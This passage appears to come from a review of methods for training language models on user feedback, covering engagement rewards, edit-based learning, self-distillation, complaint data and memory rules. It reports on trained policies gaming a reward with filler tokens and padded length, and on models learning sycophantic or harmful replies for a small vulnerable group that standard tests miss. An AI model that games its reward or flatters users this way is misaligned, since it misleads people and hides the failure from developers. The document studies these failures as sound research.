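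The broader reward also worked with real users. In a three-week test with about 6,700 people in each group, the new policy raised the share who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and positive emotion. The test did not measure whether their symptoms improved. Delayed measures would be more informative if they recorded the outcome itself. For example, a week after sending the email, the user could report whether the meeting took place on the right day.

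Even a broad reward needs a limit on how hard the policy trains against it. When Zhu and colleagues trained policies on the same 26 signals, one method produced replies that collapsed into a repeated filler token, yet the predicted return rate was still 7 points above the baseline. Another method more than doubled the length of the replies without adding much content. Both methods led simulated users to complain more and disengage more often.

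Developers can limit training by strengthening the KL penalty, giving approval a low weight or stopping early. Han and colleagues consider an approval weight of 0.1 a good compromise. Nie and colleagues aim for a reward model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and set a ceiling of 65%, although they mention 70% elsewhere. These numbers come from experience with a few versions of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

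### Tests that can block a release

The GPT-4o update shows why developers shouldn't let good user metrics outweigh a failed test. A developer could set limits before the A/B test begins, such as no significant loss of factual accuracy and no increase in how often the model accepts false corrections or rejects true ones. The developer would not release an update that broke either limit, however many users liked it.

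Accuracy should be tested separately because engagement can rise while other abilities decline. The seventh CharacterFlywheel model, the last before the public launch, solved 50.5% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. That gap may be acceptable in a product for chatting with fictional characters, but not in a general assistant. Live user reactions probably didn't cause it, since training for social chat had begun well before the launch.

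Standard sycophancy tests may also miss harm to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues ran such tests on their trained models and often found no change. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful replies, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of these users, and even a larger sample would show only a small change in the average.

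A better test would send the same request with different user backgrounds and compare the replies. In the therapy setting, for example, the user could seem independent in one version and easily led in another. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of request used in training, because a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the developer can do this, since outsiders rarely have access to the training conversations.

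## Training on the content of corrections

An edit or an objection shows what should change, which a thumbs-up does not. A developer can collect thousands of these corrections from ordinary use and train one shared model on them. Whether this improves the model depends on how the training uses the corrections and how many of them are also right for other users.

### Three ways to learn from the same edits

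Misra and colleagues compare the three readings of an edit described earlier: as a text to copy (supervised learning), as a preference over the original draft (preference learning) and as a cost to keep low (cost-based learning). The analysis makes two assumptions about users. One is the balance equation:

q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π_opt(y' | x) / π_opt(y | x)

Here q(y' | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives draft y in context x turns it into y', and π_opt is the best policy under a KL penalty. In the earlier greeting example with β = 1, the best policy opened with "Dear" about 83% of the time. Users who receive "Hey" must therefore change it to "Dear" about five times as often as users who receive "Dear" change it to "Hey". The original model also wrote "Hey" four times as often as "Dear", so about 95% of the logged edits between the two greetings would change "Hey" to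 "Dear". The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same percentage for a cost difference of 3, which is why preference learning can treat edits as ordinary comparisons.

The other assumption is that a user has at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft into the ideal response. Even with unlimited data, supervised learning only teaches the model to write what users write after editing, and that text can remain up to 1 − γ times as far from the best policy as the original drafts were. Up to a tenth of the original gap can therefore remain if γ is 90%, and up to nine-tenths if γ is 10%.

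Preference learning avoids this limit because it only needs y' to be better than y. But the log must cover the kinds of response that training might make more likely, or the comparisons will be a poor guide to them. Cost-based learning also needs good coverage, and it works best when a simple function can predict the cost.

Cost-based learning can go badly wrong when data is sparse. Suppose a log contains thousands of plain emails and only three in verse, and users happened not to edit those three. The cost model may predict almost no editing for verse, and the assistant will then write everyone's emails in verse. Misra and colleagues guard against this with a pessimistic estimate. They consider every cost model that fits the log about as well as the best one, and use the highest amount of editing that any of them predicts.

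For plain emails, these models might all predict a cost between 2.0 and 2.2, so the pessimistic estimate is 2.2. For verse, their predictions might range from 0.5 to 6, so the estimate is 6 and the assistant keeps writing plain emails. More data on verse would narrow the range and reduce the penalty. However, the assistant may avoid an unusual draft that users would have liked. Finding the highest prediction is also impractical for large models, so Misra and colleagues used pessimism only in their proofs and left cost-based learning out of their experiments.

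### Results with simulated editors

The experiments compared the other two methods on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B played a user who edited them to suit hidden preferences, such as a question-and-answer style. The preferences depended on the type of source article. A strong user corrected everything that didn't match the preferences, while a weak user corrected only some of it. Both had the same ideal text, but the strong user had a higher γ.

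The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They then tested every trained model on 200 new requests from a strong user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
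| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised learning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised learning on weak editors' summaries produced almost no improvement. Preference learning did better with weak editors, but with strong editors it made summaries worse than no training at all. Models trained with preference learning or the combined objective tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed long repetitions from every method's output before scoring it, so the untrimmed output would presumably have scored worse.

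No method was best in all four columns, and a developer may not know in advance which kind of editor produced a log. Misra and colleagues therefore train several policies and let a bandit algorithm choose among them while people use the assistant. For each request, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of requests so far and N is the number of times the algorithm has used that policy. The second term favours policies with little data. Suppose that after 20 requests, policy A has an average cost of 0.40 over 15 uses and policy B has 0.45 over 5 uses. With α = 0.3, their scores are about 0.27 and 0.22, so the algorithm tries B again in case its early results were bad luck.

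In the table, the bandit never has the lowest cost but is always within 0.09 of it. Misra and colleagues also measured each method's largest gap from the best result, which averaged 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined objective, effectively a tie. The main patterns held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test.

The users in these experiments were language models with preferences about style and format, and the score measures how much they edited the text, not whether it was accurate. In one example from the paper, the model trained on both objectives used a format that suited other articles. It wrote questions and answers for an article whose reader wanted foreshadowing and emojis.

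### Learning from the user's next message

Chat users usually object in words instead of editing the reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on those objections through self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The software takes a logged reply and calculates the probability of each token twice. The student sees only the conversation before the reply, x, while the teacher also sees the user's next message, o, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The training signal for token y_i is

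A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the assistant drafts an email that opens with "Hey", and the user replies, "More formal, please." If the probability of "Hey" is 60% without that message and 10% with it, the signal is about −1.8, and training makes "Hey" less likely. If the probability of the date is 90% with or without the message, its signal is zero and training doesn't change it. The method can therefore separate the greeting from the date, which a comparison of two whole emails can't do. HypReflect's training works similarly.

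The same calculation would pass a user's mistake on to the model. If the user wrongly replies, "No, it's on the 13th," the teacher will probably give the correct date, the 12th, a lower probability, and training will make the model less likely to say it. In the theory behind the method, under idealised assumptions, the average signal for a reply equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term, so training promotes replies the user wants, whether or not they are accurate.

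Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. To see whether the selection mattered, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random conversations. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
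| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but the model that improved most there got worse at mathematics and coding. The scores of two versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by no more than 1.8 points on any test. Training on real follow-up messages seems to have improved how the models responded but had little effect on their knowledge.

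Imitating the logged replies, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But this baseline is easy to beat, because users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the selected conversations. Training on corrected versions of the replies would have been a tougher comparison.

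The form of the feedback also affects what self-distillation teaches. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems. In one version, the teacher saw a complete reference solution, and in another, a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. The reference solution produced negative signals at almost every token, even where the student was right, because it worded the steps differently. The critique concentrated the negative signals near the errors.

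Average accuracy peaked at 35.8% with the critiques and 30.6% with the reference solutions. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported the best result from any point in training, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their critic was also a larger model that had seen a reference solution, which few users have. If the finding carries over to writing, light edits would be better training material than full rewrites, because a full rewrite also changes the good sentences and would teach the user's phrasing along with the correction.

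### Fast adaptation to one user

Self-distillation can also adapt a separate copy of the model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. A judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so 50 interactions produced only about three updates.

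In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. A longer run with Qwen3-8B introduced three compatible preferences one at a time over 1,500 interactions, and the model retained the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not measure accuracy after this personalisation. Their judge's instructions covered style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and included the line "Do NOT judge factual correctness." They did test accuracy after the general training on WildChat, when Qwen3-8B's TruthfulQA score went from 36.6% to 36.5%. That result is weak evidence about a model that has adapted to one person's style in a few updates. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for a warm tone increased factual errors, so the personalised models need to be checked for such errors too.

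The win rates have other limits. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, so the method may have learned that model's standard for a casual summary. The test requests were also new but of the same general kind as the earlier ones, so the win rates can't show whether a preference for casual summaries would wrongly carry over to a legal letter.

Irrelevant messages seem to do little harm. In one example, a user responds to a drafted email by asking the model to multiply two numbers, and the signals for the email's tokens are close to zero. A user who repeatedly encourages evasive or unsafe replies is a greater danger, because those messages are relevant and can produce strong signals. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest that the teacher's prompt could include principles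 for interpreting feedback, but they haven't tested this.

### Mixed results from real complaints

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took requests from LMSYS and WildChat whose answers appeared to have drawn complaints, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one using only the request and one also using the failed answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on 20,000 conversations with one kind of answer or the other.

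GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

| Training log and model | MT-Bench, without / with the complaint | WildBench, without / with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
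| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its original 26.0. On WildBench, fresh answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well as those to requests that had led to complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The training examples make this plausible. In the earlier pasta example, the model would learn to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, although the user didn't ask for one in that request.

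Poor detection of complaints may also have contributed. In a test on fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages the automatic detector flagged were feedback of any kind, and only 30% of those it flagged as complaints were complaints. Much of the training data may therefore have been ordinary remarks mislabelled as corrections.

Praise also has problems as a training signal. In both logs, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request. They also scored how specific and complex the requests were, among other qualities. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise averaged 0.18 and random ones 0.31, partly because many users were praising the model to encourage it to break its rules. In WildChat, requests that led to praise had the highest average, 0.33, but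 random ones averaged 0.31. A developer who rewards praised replies could therefore get quite different results from the two logs.

### Corrections that model judges miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underestimate feedback because model judges miss genuine corrections. To test this on answers with known mistakes, they took 500 difficult requests, mostly about coding, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then added one error at a time. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones.

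This produced 2,000 flawed answers, each with simulated feedback that gave the right fix. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. All figures are percentages.

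| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 34.0 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 54.0 |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's tables give fix rates of 49.2% and 80.8% instead of 42.7% and 77.9%, but feedback helped a lot by either set of figures. Less specific feedback helped less. Naming the problem without giving the fix raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 10.

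Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the judge's failures partly to style bias, since revisions without feedback more often improved the tone or layout but left the error in place. Judges were also less accurate on errors they couldn't have fixed on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for problems it had solved without feedback, but 72.2% for problems it had solved only with feedback. A developer who relies on such a judge may discard the corrections that contain information the model doesn't already have.

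The size of this bias is uncertain because the test depends on another model's verdicts about which answers were fixed. These verdicts agreed well with human labels on planted errors (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On real feedback, kappa was only 0.24 in a sample of 63 cases. Many answers counted as fixed in the lower half of the table may not have been fixed, so the judge's 34.0% is weak evidence of bias.

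Even a low error rate in the verdicts matters for the planted errors. If the verdicts wrongly counted 3% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful revisions without feedback as failures, about 50 of the 205 cases behind the 54.6% figure would be successful revisions, and the judge would not have been wrong to choose them. The bias also varied between models. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time.

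Liu and colleagues' results partly support the claim about judges. Their reward model compared two GPT-4o-mini answers to LMSYS requests, one based on the complaint and one written from scratch. It preferred the answer based on the complaint 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint and 48% of the time when it could. Hiding the complaint had therefore concealed much of the benefit of using it, but the answer based on it had no advantage even when the reward model saw the complaint.

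Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that accurate feedback helps a model repair the answer it concerns. They expect this benefit to carry over to training but didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues did train models, and found that training on repaired answers to some requests doesn't always make a model better at others. Neither study shows what happens when the user is wrong, because the planted errors always came with correct feedback and the real feedback was not checked against known facts.

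### Choosing which corrections to share

A developer can improve the training data by removing corrections that suit only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered real feedback this way and kept 47.9% of it. Their filter kept remarks about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information, and removed matters of taste and requirements that depended on one user's situation.

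About 8% of the sampled decisions that a human reviewer could assess were wrong. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, the filter would pass 479 to a shared model, and if errors were equally common among those, nearly 40 would not belong there. The filter also checks only whether a correction concerns everyone, not whether it is true, so a confident but false claim about chemistry could pass. Before training a shared model on a factual correction, a developer should check it against a reliable source or look for independent reports of the same error.

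Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the remaining feedback may be useful for personalisation. A system could save the request for a vegan recipe in that user's memory, with a note that it concerns food. It should apply a change of date from 12 to 13 March only to that meeting, and it can set aside an ambiguous edit until the user makes a similar one.

Some corrections, such as a bank's rule about refunds, apply to only one organisation and can be learned without changing the model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with simulated customer service at a bank. After each conversation, an assistant wrote a short rule about when to take a particular action and stored it for later use. Mistral Large attempted each of 97 tasks four times. It succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times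 as often when it also received the right sequence of actions after a failure. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These gains come partly from the assistant remembering the solution to a task it had already seen. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system, and every correction in their test was right. A bad stored rule is easier to remove than a bad change to the weights, which matters more when corrections are less reliable.
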